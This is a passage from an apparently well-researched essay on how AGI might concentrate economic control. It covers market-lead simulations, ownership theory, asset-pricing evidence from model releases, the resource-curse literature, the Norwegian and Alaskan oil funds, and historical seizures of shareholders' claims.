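Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with randomly chosen values. The gap between leader and follower eventually closed in only about 20 per cent of them. In the most extreme runs, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years, and 96 per cent of these runs involved AI that sped up its own improvement. These percentages aren't probabilities of real outcomes, because Sytsma drew the strength of that effect evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, so a technology lead reinforced itself by assumption in five eighths of the runs.

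When investment responded quickly, lengthening the initial head start from 3 months to 24 raised the share of extreme outcomes from 46 to 62 per cent, but the share of runs in which the gap closed stayed at about 20 per cent. Whether a lead lasted therefore depended on the feedback and hardly at all on the length of the head start.

Raschka's 93-day lag could therefore be harmless or the start of a permanent lead. Epoch AI's average lag rose from three months to four, which doesn't look like a runaway lead, but the early stage of one might look much the same. A lag that kept growing while closed models also improved faster would be stronger evidence of a runaway lead.

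### Central ownership in the rest of the economy

AGI could also concentrate control among the firms that use it, even if many companies sold it. In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no central planner could collect the local knowledge scattered among individuals. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that AI weakens this case for keeping ownership and decisions local.

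They extend Grossman and Hart's theory of ownership to cases such as a café chain. A manager who owns her café has reason to learn the neighbourhood's tastes, because she could still use that knowledge if she fell out with the chain. As long as only she has this knowledge, the chain can't run the café well without her, and more is produced overall if she owns the ovens.

AI can record what she knows and pass it to headquarters, which can then coordinate all the cafés. Let λ be the factor by which coordination raises the value of her extra effort, and α the fraction of the uncoordinated value that she could get on her own. Under the model's rule for dividing income, her reward for extra effort includes a term proportional to λ/6 if the chain owns the café, and to 1/6 + α/2 if she does. Headquarters always has stronger incentives under central ownership. Central ownership is therefore certain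 to produce more if:

**λ > 1 + 3α**

If she could get 20 per cent on her own, coordination would have to raise the value of her effort by more than 60 per cent.

Headquarters must also be able to process what it learns. In a version with 100 cafés and the same α, central ownership is preferable only if coordination multiplies the value of effort by about 2.4 when headquarters can handle 50 cafés, or by 1.2 when it can handle all 100. AI makes central ownership more attractive by raising that capacity.

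Central ownership may raise total output and still leave a café manager poorer. Once the chain she works for owns both the café and a record of what she knows, she has much less to bargain with.

Retailing began to change in this direction long before AGI was in prospect. In the 1980s, the bakery chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell its shops when to bake and when to hand out samples. The four largest firms' share of American retailing has risen from under 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite research linking concentration to spending on information technology, but we can't tell from this history how much further AI would increase concentration.

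Goldfarb points out in a published reply, *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, that knowledge can also move from the centre to local businesses. Much of a franchise's expertise in marketing and supply chains is at headquarters. With AI, an independent restaurant owner could forecast demand and manage stock as well as a chain does, and might no longer need to belong to one. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that this could happen, but still expect central ownership to prevail where local businesses depend heavily on one another.

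Goldfarb's optimism depends on the restaurant owner being able to buy a capable model at a reasonable price. Goldfarb expects competition between several models to limit developers' power. If a single company sold AGI, it could charge independent owners most of what they gained by leaving the chain.

### Few sellers and few deciders

Many companies can sell AGI and still depend on one supplier. In the earlier example, suppose AI companies compete fully but all need a chip that only one firm makes. The chip maker earns most by charging 4 above cost, which raises the price of the AI service from 2 to 6. Buyers gain 8, the same as they would from a single AI company that made its own chips at cost. If there were only two AI companies, each would add its own margin to the chip maker's, raising the price to 7.33 and reducing buyers' gain to 3.6.

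Goldstein and Salib accept that chip manufacturing is more concentrated than the market for AI models. They name TSMC, which makes chips for other companies, and ASML, which makes the machines that print them. They take no view on whether such firms will keep their position, and note that AMD, Intel and Google are trying to win AI chip business from Nvidia. But new chip designers need a factory to make their chips, so more competition in design might not end the dependence on one manufacturer.

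A supplier can also use its position to choose who succeeds. Writers at the LPE Project, which publishes work on law and political economy, warn that a cloud company with its own AI models could favour them over the models of rivals that rent its computers. A rival with a better model might then be unable to serve its customers.

AI companies could be powerful even with low profits. In Goldstein and Salib's scenario, the four companies earn tiny margins but have automated about 6 per cent of the world economy, and are still "immensely powerful". Competition would limit what each could do alone, since a company with a 1 per cent margin can't spend much on its owner's projects or turn away many customers. The companies could do much more if they acted together, or if someone could give orders to all of them.

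A government might be able to cut a customer off from AGI even if several companies sell it. If one of ten companies refuses a customer, the customer can try the other nine, but this doesn't help if the government has told all ten to refuse. An open-weight model the customer had already downloaded would still work, as long as they could get the chips to run it.

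## Asset prices: what investors pay for exposure to AI and for votes

A household that fears losing its wages to AI can buy shares in AI companies. If those companies end up with most of the country's income, their dividends could replace some of the lost pay, so the shares would work like insurance. The price investors pay for AI shares might therefore reflect how much protection they expect. Some investors also pay extra for shares that carry votes, and that premium is a rough measure of how much they value control.

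### AI shares as insurance

*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models a household that buys AI shares to hedge against a singularity, meaning a sudden jump in AI productivity. (Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, wrote the outline and the tests, and AI agents wrote most of the paper.) In the main example, the singularity raises total consumption by 50 per cent but halves the household's share, so a family that spent $60,000 a year can spend only $45,000 afterwards. The gains go to people with private AI equity that the household can't buy, such as founders' stakes and shares in companies that don't exist yet.

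It can buy publicly traded AI stocks, but they are only a partial hedge. Their dividends rise to 3.2 times the old level in a singularity, while other companies' dividends rise to 1.2 times. This difference affects what the household will pay for each dollar of yearly dividends:

| Yearly chance of a singularity | Price-dividend ratio, AI stocks | Price-dividend ratio, other stocks |
|---|---|---|
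| None | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| 0.1% | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| 0.5% | 15.5 | 11.1 |
| 1% | 26.5 | 13.3 |

With a 1 per cent chance of a singularity, AI stocks cost twice as much per dollar of dividends as other stocks, and almost three times as much as they would with no chance of one. Such a small probability matters because AI dividends triple in a singularity, when the household is poorer and values extra money more. Chen assumes strong risk aversion, so a 25 per cent fall in consumption makes an extra dollar about three times as valuable. In valuing next year's AI dividend, the household therefore gives a singularity about ten times the weight that its probability alone would justify, compared with about four times for other stocks. The effect builds up because a share is a claim on every future year's dividend.

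Insurance at this price isn't a bargain. In the model, $10,000 of AI stocks pays $377 a year in dividends before a singularity and $1,208 after it, leaving aside ordinary growth. The same amount in other stocks pays $752 before and $902 after. To offset a $15,000 fall in spending with the rise in AI dividends alone, the family would need about $181,000 of AI stocks beyond what it already owned.

High prices also do not mean that households as a group are protected. Chen's 25 per cent fall already includes the returns on the public shares households hold. One family can do better by buying more shares, but only if another investor sells them.

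Chen compares the model with the technology-heavy NASDAQ index, which has risen roughly 50 per cent more than the S&P 500 since 2015. The difference is consistent with investors buying technology stocks as insurance, but also with optimism about technology profits, and Chen accepts that part of it reflects earnings growth. The risk of extinction lowers the price of AI stocks in the model, because no one would be left to receive dividends. If a fifth of singularities killed everyone, AI stocks would cost 1.7 times as much as other stocks instead of twice as much.

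The model is more encouraging about transfers. Suppose the government taxes AI owners after a singularity and pays the money to households, and that waste grows with the tax rate, taking 5 per cent of the revenue at a 10 per cent tax and 15 per cent at a 30 per cent tax. Chen's formula gives these changes in the household's consumption:

| Tax on AI owners | Economy grows by half, household's share halves | Economy grows tenfold, household's share falls to a twentieth |
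|---|---|---|
| None | −25% | −50% |
| 10% | −12% | +81% |
| 30% | +11% | +302% |

In the tenfold case, even a very wasteful government could use transfers to make the household much richer than before. Chen concludes that it may be worth designing such transfers in advance. They would also lower the price of AI stocks, because households would need less insurance. A low price could therefore mean that investors trust the government to make the transfers, rather than that they doubt AI.

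Chen also argues that households that cannot insure themselves may want to block AI even when a good outcome is more likely than a bad one. Chen acknowledges that the formal result is wrong as written, though it holds if the risk of extinction is left out.

The model's results all depend on the assumptions that companies pay their dividends and that the state can tax AI owners when they are richest. The distribution version of the claim is about whether either assumption would hold, so the model can't be used to test it.

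### Why growth or catastrophe should raise interest rates

Share prices are a poor guide to when AGI will arrive. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) note that the company that builds AGI may be private, may have promised to cap its profits, or may be nationalised. Faster growth can also lower share prices if it raises the interest rate investors use to discount future profits more than it raises those profits.

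They look instead at real interest rates, which are interest rates after inflation. People who expect to be much richer soon have little reason to save, and some will want to borrow against their future income. People who expect to be dead have little reason to save either. In both cases there are fewer lenders for each borrower, and interest rates rise. The simplest version of the rule is:

**r = ρ + γg**

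Here *r* is the real interest rate and *g* is the yearly growth of consumption per person. ρ is the sum of people's impatience and the yearly chance of extinction, and γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. If ρ is 1 per cent and γ is 1, growth of 1 per cent a year gives an interest rate of 2 per cent. Growth of 30 per cent, which Chow and colleagues use to define transformative AI that goes well, gives 31 per cent. A 5 per cent yearly chance of extinction would add about five percentage points to the interest rate even if growth didn't change.

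To test the link with growth, they compared ten-year real interest rates with professional growth forecasts, using data from up to 89 countries. When forecasters raised expected growth by one percentage point, real rates rose by between 0.2 and 1 point, and by 0.53 on average. This supports the view that higher expected growth raises real rates, but changes in expected growth accounted for at most a tenth of the variation in rate changes. The data also contain nothing close to growth of 30 per cent a year.

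The evidence on extinction is less direct, because it comes from how individuals respond to changes in their own life expectancy. In Malawi, people saved more when a new AIDS treatment lengthened their expected lives. Americans who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

Real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low when Chow and colleagues first published the argument as a forum post. They thought that either investors expected transformative AI to be decades away or the market was badly wrong. Later research has added a third possibility, that investors expect AI to make the world richer without making the people who buy safe bonds richer.

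### What bonds did when new models came out

A bond's yield is the yearly return that a buyer gets at today's price. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, tracked US government bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They should have risen if investors took a new model as a sign of explosive growth or catastrophe.

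Other news also moves bonds, so Andrews and Farboodi repeated the calculation with thousands of sets of random dates. Allowing for the number of bonds tested, they found a 4 per cent probability that a move as large as the one in the three weeks either side of a release would occur by chance. For six weeks either side, the probability was 13 per cent, so the longer-lasting effect is less certain.

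They then divided the releases by whether forecasters on Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events, moved their estimate for the arrival of general AI closer. Forecasters did so near 17 of the release dates. Yields fell significantly around those dates but not around the other 13.

Taken literally, the simple rule implies that faster AI progress made investors expect slower growth, or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome. Over all 30 releases, expected annual growth would have fallen by about 1.5 percentage points, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 2.9 percentage points. Andrews and Farboodi find these numbers surprisingly large and consider other explanations.

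One reason faster growth may not raise interest rates is that the gains may go to the wrong people. *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, a 2026 paper by the economist Caleb Maresca (abstract on the blog Marginal Revolution), models an economy in which AI automates most human labour. Growth rises from 2 to 11 per cent a year, yet the safe interest rate falls to almost zero, and the extra return on shares over safe assets rises from 6 per cent to more than 20. Andrews and Farboodi explain that the people who set the price of safe bonds may miss out on AI's gains or earn less from their work. They expect to be poorer while the economy grows, so they want to save more.

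In Maresca's economy, the savings version of the claim would therefore depend heavily on what a family had saved in. Money in government bonds would earn next to nothing while shareholders became rich.

AI may also push yields down by making the rich richer, if they put much of the gain into bonds. Faster growth could also make the US government more likely to repay its debts, though Andrews and Farboodi found little sign of that in the price of insurance against a US default. They can't tell which of the remaining explanations is right.

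They also looked at the share price of Nvidia, which makes chips for several AI developers, and found no consistent response to the releases. If investors were buying AI stocks as insurance against rapid progress, one might expect good news about progress to raise the price. Thirty dates are too few to rule this out for such a volatile share, but the result does not support Chen's theory.

Nearly all the models in the study were closed. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, added open-weight models, bringing the sample to 24 closed and 23 open. Long-term bond yields fell by about a tenth of a percentage point around the typical closed release and rose by about the same amount around the typical open one. Across all 47 releases, the effect was roughly zero.

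Perhaps investors think open models will spread the gains more widely. If so, this is the closest thing in bond prices to a measure of how investors value concentrated control. But firms may instead expect to borrow more to adapt and run open models themselves. The rise was also hard to distinguish from the general trend in some of Björkegren's tests. Unlike Andrews and Farboodi, Björkegren found no meaningful difference between releases that moved forecasts of AGI earlier and those that moved them later.

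Interest rates have risen overall in this period, but the results in Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, give no reason to credit AI with the increase, so it may not be the signal that Chow and colleagues were waiting for. Many estimates of the long-run real rate in the United States, the rate that would prevail once temporary shocks had passed, have gone up by about one percentage point since 2020. The changes in the three-day windows around AI releases added up to a fall of 0.23 to 0.35 points, though investors could have changed their minds about AI on other days. News about government budgets explained about a fifth of the rise, and most of it remains unexplained.

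We couldn't conclude much from a small increase in the safe rate anyway. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) calculate that current spending on AI makes sense if investors expect long-term growth of about 7 per cent a year, with a large risk of being wrong. That would raise the safe rate by only about half a percentage point, because people who face more risk also want more safe savings. Under the simple rule with γ = 1, a rise in growth from 2 to 7 per cent would raise the rate by five points.

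Maresca's earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, reaches almost the opposite result from the 2026 one. In its model, a household's wealth when AGI arrives determines how much AI labour it controls. Competition for that control raises one-year interest rates to between 10 and 16 per cent, compared with about 3 per cent without it. Households accept a lower return from productive capital because owning it also gives them more control over AI labour later.

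### What buyers pay for control

In ordinary companies, the amount investors pay for votes can be measured. If a company's voting shares sell for $110 and its non-voting shares, which pay the same dividends, sell for $100, the voting premium is 10 per cent. Investors pay this premium because votes can help someone win control of the company. Control brings private benefits, which are benefits that other shareholders don't get, such as jobs for the controller's relatives.

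Sales of controlling stakes give another measure of what control is worth. If a buyer pays $135 a share for 40 per cent of a company, and the shares trade at $100 once the deal is public, the buyer has paid an extra $35 a share for benefits that ordinary shareholders won't receive, because the market price already includes any improvement that investors expect the new owner to make for everyone. The extra $35 on 40 per cent of the shares equals 14 per cent of the company's market value.

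In *Private Benefits of Control*, Dyck and Zingales (2004) applied this method to 393 sales in 39 countries. The average value of control was also 14 per cent, and country averages ranged from −4 to 65 per cent. Control was worth more where capital markets were less developed and ownership was more concentrated. It was worth less where newspapers had many readers and the state enforced its taxes well, presumably because controllers had more trouble hiding what they took.

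On that average, control of an AGI company worth $1 trillion would be worth $140 billion. That leaves 86 per cent of the value with the shareholders as a group, which seems to count against the distribution version of the claim. But the companies in the sample operated under governments much stronger than they were. A controller who took too much could lose a lawsuit or go to prison, so buyers paid only for what they expected to take without being punished.

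Suppose the courts let a controller take only 5 per cent of a company's value, but AGI would let her ignore them and take 80 per cent. A buyer who thinks this has a one in ten chance of happening would pay up to 12.5 per cent of the company's value for control (0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 80). That is below the average price of control in Dyck and Zingales's sample, even though shareholders would lose most of their money if this happened.

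Sales data also exclude controllers who won't sell. A founder who wants to decide what AGI is used for may refuse every offer, so there is no sale price from which to estimate how much she values that power. Even a perfect measure of private benefits would count only what the controller gains. Refusing to serve a small country might greatly harm its people without benefiting her at all.

Votes could also be worth less than these figures imply. If officials can tell an AGI company what to do, its voting shares give their holders only part of the control. A small voting premium at an AI developer could therefore mean that investors trust its managers, or that they expect the government to take control.

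### Payoffs that prices leave out

In *Pricing Transformative AI*, an earlier version of their study, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) show that "doom", in which investors die, and "bliss", in which they can have everything for free, have identical effects on asset prices. Investors would have no use for a dividend in either world, so a payoff there adds nothing to what they will pay for an asset today. Prices therefore can't show which of the two outcomes investors expect.

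These worlds also drop out of any comparison between two assets that pay on the same date. An investor who thinks there is an even chance that money will be worthless by 2040 will still choose AI shares over supermarket shares if they pay better in the other half of cases. High prices for AI shares relative to others are therefore no sign that investors expect wealth to keep its value. (Andrews and Farboodi did find that ordinary bonds rose in price relative to inflation-linked ones around model releases. A change in the chance of doom or bliss couldn't have caused this by itself, so investors must also have changed their minds about worlds where money still matters.)

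If the controllers don't honour shareholders' claims, the shareholder is still alive and may badly need the money, but the share pays nothing, so that possibility adds nothing to its price either. Leaving aside interest and attitudes to risk, a share is worth $100 today if it has an 80 per cent chance of paying $125 and otherwise pays nothing. It is also worth $100 if it has a 10 per cent chance of paying $1,000. A family living on its shares would be much safer in the first case, but someone who sees only the price can't tell the two cases apart, because the price combines the size of the payout with *p*, the chance in the income formula that a claim is honoured.

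We can learn even less from prices about the use version of the claim. If an AGI company can earn the same profit by advising either of two candidates in an election, its shares will cost the same whichever one it chooses.

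## Historical evidence: resource wealth, public dividends and seized shares

Some people already live partly on income they did nothing to produce, and some owners have lost claims that looked secure. The closest existing parallel to an AGI economy is probably the oil state, whose government can pay its officials and soldiers without taxing wages.

### Oil as a model for AGI

The "resource curse" is the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and stay poorer than others. *The Intelligence Curse*, an April 2025 series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine (who also writes as L Rudolf L), compares AGI to oil. They argue that most governments tax wages and profits, so they earn more when their citizens are productive and have a selfish reason to pay for schools, roads and reliable courts. In their account, a government that lives on oil needs only enough of these to export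 its oil.

AGI would resemble oil because it takes a lot of capital to produce, few organisations would control it, and whoever sold or taxed it wouldn't need workers for revenue. Drago and Laine expect AGI's effects to be worse than oil's. Oil runs out, which gives even a selfish ruler a reason to develop other industries, and an oil state still employs people as soldiers, clerks and engineers. AI doesn't run out, and with robots it could do those jobs too. A government might also hesitate to tax its AI companies to fund a universal basic income, for fear of falling behind countries that didn't tax theirs.

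They apply the same reasoning to the hope that people will always want human teachers. Parents may well prefer a person, but parents without wages can't pay one, and the state would no longer profit from educating their children.

Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes made up an average of 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil provides about 30 per cent of state revenue in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. If other countries came to depend that heavily on AI companies for revenue, Drago and Laine would conclude that the curse was taking hold. But Norwegians live very well, so this measure can show that a government no longer needs its people's taxes without showing how it will treat them.

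Their starkest example is the Democratic Republic of Congo, which has an estimated $24 trillion of untapped minerals and where about 73.5 per cent of people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because untapped minerals produce no income and the country's long wars would probably have kept it poor even without the minerals.

### Whether oil makes rulers neglect their people

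*The Intelligence Curse* takes a more useful comparison from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned just over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, and each had an autocrat who took power that decade and ruled through 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's small circle kept the oil money.

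Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to rulers' fear of revolt. Oman's sultan was fighting a rebellion when he came to power, and rulers who face a credible threat of revolt tend to build welfare states, as the bargaining theory of democracy would predict. Drago and Laine don't find this reassuring, because a ruler who makes concessions under threat can return to repression later, and one with AI surveillance and cheap armed drones may never feel threatened.

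In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997. States that depended more on oil exports were more authoritarian, even outside the Middle East. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but farm exports did not. Ross found some support for three explanations: low taxes and generous spending reduce pressure for democracy, oil pays for more police and soldiers, and people in oil states don't move into the kinds of education and work that tend to produce demands for democracy. In *The Oil Curse* (2012), he wrote that oil states in the developing world were 50 per cent more likely than other developing countries to have autocratic rulers.

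Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that comparing countries in this way can mistake older differences for the effects of oil. Saudi Arabia was a monarchy before anyone found oil there. A badly run dictatorship may also depend on oil exports because no other industry has grown. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* they therefore used data from 1800 to 2006 to check whether each country became less democratic as it relied more on resources. They found no such pattern, and many of their tests pointed to a small benefit to democracy.

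In a 2014 paper, Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data and found that oil began to hinder moves to democracy only after the 1970s. Before then, foreign companies controlled most of the oil and kept much of the profit. When governments across the developing world nationalised their oil industries, the money went directly to rulers. This explanation fits both sets of results fairly well, although the period since 1980 is short and other things changed too.

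If Andersen and Ross are right, finding oil does little harm to democracy until the government controls the income. By the same reasoning, nationalising AGI would be riskier than it sounds, because a government that owned the systems could stop taxing its citizens and stop needing their consent. Leaving the income with private companies avoids this danger, but a few executives would then control the money.

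The evidence that resources slow economic growth is weaker. *Natural Resources and Economic Growth*, a 2016 meta-analysis by Tomas Havranek, Roman Horvath and Ayaz Zeynalov, collected 605 estimates from 43 studies. About 40 per cent of the research had found a negative effect, 40 per cent no effect and 20 per cent a positive one. The meta-analysis found little support for a general resource curse after adjusting for differences in method and for journals' preference for striking results. Results depended heavily on whether a study accounted for the quality of a country's institutions.

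Institutions that predate a windfall may also protect democracy. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. A windfall therefore seems most dangerous for people who don't already have some control over their government. This is more hopeful for today's democracies than the title *The Intelligence Curse* suggests, if their institutions can survive a much larger shock than oil.

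### How far the comparison goes

Oil states depend on foreign workers, who buy petrol with their wages and make the cars, medicines and weapons that the states' rulers buy. Even a government that needs nothing from its own people therefore depends on an outside world in which labour has value. If every large economy were automated, that outside world would disappear, and there is no evidence from oil states of what would happen then.

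The Gulf monarchies also complicate the idea that governments look after the people whose work they need. Foreigners make up nearly nine tenths of the population of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates and do most of the work in private companies. The economy depends on them, but they get little of the oil money and can't vote, and the government can deport anyone who organises a strike. Citizens, whose work matters much less to the economy, get a share of the oil money through public jobs, subsidies and free services. But the rulers still rely on citizens for loyal officers and officials, and AGI might end that reliance too.

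Oil is also a steadier source of income than an AI model. A barrel of oil keeps its value when another producer finds a better way to drill, but a government or company that relied on AI for income would have to keep investing to stay ahead of cheaper rivals.

### Who owns the Norwegian and Alaskan funds

Norway and Alaska are the best-known places where oil money reaches ordinary people. Each puts it into a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned fund of shares and other assets. Trammell and Ho use them to illustrate two kinds of benefit, cash payments to residents in Alaska and public services in Norway.

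Norway had unusually good institutions before it found oil. Steinar Holden, a Norwegian economist quoted by Drago and Laine, notes that it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with a capable bureaucracy, working courts and an active press. Its oil fund was worth 22,014 billion kroner on 30 September 2026, after falling by 670 billion kroner in three months, according to NRK's *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026). That is about 3.9 million kroner for each of Norway's 5.6 million people.

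The Norwegian state owns the Government Pension Fund, which is meant to help pay for pensions and spread the oil wealth across generations, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The Government Pension Fund 2025* (2025). No Norwegian has an account in the fund. The Norwegian government's *Provisions on the Management of the Government Pension Fund* allows withdrawals only for the state budget and only by a resolution of parliament. Under the Norwegian government's *Government Pension Fund Act* (2020), the fund can't have obligations to private parties and nobody can sue it. Retired Norwegians can claim a pension from the state under the national insurance rules, but they have no claim on the fund itself.

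Under a spending rule described by the IMF (2025), parliament's transfers from the fund should average about 3 per cent of its value, the return it can expect after inflation. According to the Norwegian government's *The Revised National Budget* (2026), planned spending in 2026 was 2.7 per cent of the fund, equal to 12.6 per cent of the trend output of the economy outside oil and shipping. At the fund's September value, 2.7 per cent would be about 594 billion kroner, or 106,000 kroner per person.

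The Norwegian government's *Fiscal policy in 2026* records that officials lowered the expected return used in the fiscal rule from 4 per cent to 3, starting with the 2018 budget. At the fund's present size, the difference is about 220 billion kroner a year. The change was prudent because interest rates had fallen, but citizens could not have stopped it in court.

Alaska's smaller fund held $91.9 billion on 30 June 2026, or about $124,000 for each of the state's roughly 740,000 residents, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *APFC Board Approves Audited FY26 Financials and Advances FY28 Budget Proposal* (2026). The state constitution requires the principal to stay invested, but the legislature can spend a separate reserve of past earnings, which made up about $18 billion of the total.

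| | Norway | Alaska |
|---|---|---|
| Legal owner | The state | The state |
| Who decides the yearly payout | Parliament, guided by the 3 per cent rule | The legislature, subject to the governor's veto |
| What people receive | Public services and lower taxes | Public services and a cash dividend |
| What the constitution protects | No individual payment | The principal, but no individual payment |
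| What a citizen can enforce | Pension and other rights against the state, but nothing against the fund | An eligible resident's share of whatever the state approves that year |

Even the division between principal and spendable earnings in Alaska's fund depends partly on yearly votes. Inflation reduces what the principal can buy, so the legislature can move earnings into it to make up the loss. In the 2026 fiscal year this would have taken an estimated $1.5 billion, but lawmakers approved no transfer, so the money remained available for them to spend.

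Neither fund gives citizens much say in what AI systems do. Norway's central bank votes the fund's shares independently of the finance ministry, and the fund holds only about 1.5 per cent of the shares in the world's listed companies. Norwegians may share in the profits of every large listed AI company without being able to direct any of them.

### Alaska's dividend and the 2016 veto

Alaska started paying its residents in 1982, after the US Supreme Court struck down an earlier plan that gave more to people who had lived there longer. Under state law, 21 per cent of the fund's net income over five years was calculated, and half of that amount was divided equally among eligible residents. The fund had earned about $13 billion over the five years that counted for the 2016 payment. Twenty-one per cent of that was about $2.7 billion, and half of this, $1.362 billion, would have paid each eligible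 resident a little over $2,000.

The legislature approved that sum in May 2016. Alaska was short of money because the oil price had collapsed, and in June Governor Bill Walker used his veto to reduce the transfer to $695.65 million. An override needed the votes of three quarters of the legislature, which met in July but didn't vote on one. Each resident received $1,022.

State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators sued. They argued that the 1976 constitutional amendment that created the fund allowed the legislature to commit the fund's income to dividends permanently. If so, the money would move automatically each year, and a governor could not veto it.

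The Alaska Supreme Court ruled against the plaintiffs in *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017). Alaska's constitution forbids the state to earmark revenue in advance, because its framers wanted the legislature and governor to decide spending priorities each year. A 1976 amendment made an exception for mineral revenue going into the Permanent Fund. It also sent the fund's income to the state's general account "unless otherwise provided by law", and Wielechowski argued that those words exempted the income from the ban too. The court held that they only let the legislature put the income in a different account. The justices reasoned that such a large exception would have caused public debate in 1976, and they found no sign of any.

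The dividend's long history didn't persuade the court either. Lawmakers had voted to approve the transfer every year since 1982, apparently because they suspected an automatic one might be unconstitutional. The court had called the transfer automatic in a 1994 case, but the justices said nobody had asked them then to decide whether it was. They concluded that the dividend "must compete for annual legislative funding just as other state programs".

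Wielechowski told the Juneau Empire (*Alaska Supreme Court upholds PFD veto*) that the governor and the legislature could now ignore a law requiring them to pay the dividend. *Alaska's 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (Brooks, 2025) reports that the dividend formula is still in state law but that legislators don't have to follow it.

| Year | Dividend paid | What the formula would have paid |
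|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $1,022 | Over $2,000 |
| 2017 | $1,100 | About $2,350 |
| 2023 | $1,312 | About $3,900 |

The formula figure for 2017 comes from Alaska Public Media's *PFD announcement fanfare is gone as dividends are cut in half* (2017), and the 2023 figure comes from the governor's budget proposal, as reported in the Juneau Empire's *This year’s official Permanent Fund dividend*. In 2022 residents received $3,284, including about $650 in energy relief. The 2026 payment was $1,200. Sabbatini (2026) explains in *Payment of $1,200 PFDs begins Oct. 1* that $200 of this was energy relief, which the state could afford because the Iran war had raised oil prices. The remaining $1,000 matched the 2025 dividend, which had been the lowest ever after adjusting for inflation.

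The fund has meanwhile grown, returning 12.42 per cent in the 2026 fiscal year. It has committed $4 billion to the state for the following year, or about $5,400 per resident. Alaskans' *T* in the income formula fell while the profit behind it rose, because elected officials chose to spend the money on other things.

They mostly spent it on public services. Brooks estimates that the fund covers 50 to 60 per cent of the cost of running the state in an ordinary year, so a smaller dividend pays for schools and health care that Alaskans also use. But the dividend is the same for everyone, including children, so a $1,000 cut costs a family of four $4,000, which is a tenth of a $40,000 income and a hundredth of a $400,000 one. An income tax, which Alaska doesn't have, would have taken more from the richer family.

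The ruling leaves Alaskans in a position similar to that of ordinary shareholders, who usually can't force a company to declare a dividend. Unlike shareholders, Alaskans can't sell their place in the fund, and they lose the dividend if they move away. They can, however, vote on who sets the payment. According to Brooks, lawmakers since 2020 have approved larger dividends in election years than in other years, which suggests that voters have some influence over the amount.

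Alaska has also paid the dividend every year since 1982, through several oil crashes. Alaska's experience therefore supports the distribution version of the claim in a mild form. People's income from the fund depends on politicians' decisions, but those politicians need to win elections. Anyone designing a public fund of AI shares would have to choose whether to let politicians set the payout or write it into a constitution, which protects recipients better but leaves less money for emergencies.

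### Owners who lost their claims

A household that doesn't trust politicians could buy its own shares. This worked in Britain and the United States for most of the past century, but it failed completely in some other large markets.

In late 1917, the new Bolshevik government in Russia stopped dividend payments and banned trading in shares, and the following June it nationalised large industry. It also cancelled the old government's debts by decree. The decree gave foreign bondholders nothing, but it promised replacement bonds to Russians of modest means who held up to 10,000 roubles of domestic bonds. All the bondholders had held the same kind of legal claim, and the new government chose which claims to honour. Eighty years later, Russia agreed to pay France $400 million for its citizens' losses, a tiny fraction of what they had lent and invested.

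China took over private companies more gradually. Communist forces took Shanghai in May 1949 and closed its stock exchange in June, but many Chinese businessmen kept their firms for several more years. In 1956 the state took over most of the remaining private companies and paid the former owners interest, generally 5 per cent a year on an official valuation. These owners lost their control rights but kept a cash-flow right. The payments stopped in 1966, at the start of the Cultural Revolution, and the former owners had no way to make the state resume them.

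Both seizures followed revolutions that claimed to act for workers and peasants. After AGI, a revolution like that might have little chance against an automated army, which would make owners safer from revolt. But the army would protect only the owners its commander wanted to protect.

Investors can also keep legal ownership of shares but be unable to sell them or freely use the dividends. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the Moscow Exchange suspended share trading for almost a month. When it reopened, Russia stopped foreigners from selling and paid dividends owed to investors from "unfriendly" countries into restricted accounts. Western sanctions also blocked many transactions. The companies still existed and Russians could still trade their shares, but the shares were worth almost nothing to Western investors. In March 2022, the index company MSCI removed them from its indexes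 at a price of practically zero.

Norway's fund was among the trapped investors. It held Russian shares worth about 27 billion kroner at the end of 2021, and the government ordered it to sell them when selling was no longer possible. The fund could bear the loss because those shares were only about 0.2 per cent of its value.

Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves in 2022, close to half the total. Many people would defend the freeze as a response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but it shows that a state can lose access to its foreign assets if its relations with the countries that hold them break down. A poor country that bought shares in American AI companies to prepare for AGI would take the same risk.

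### Stock-market records without the failures

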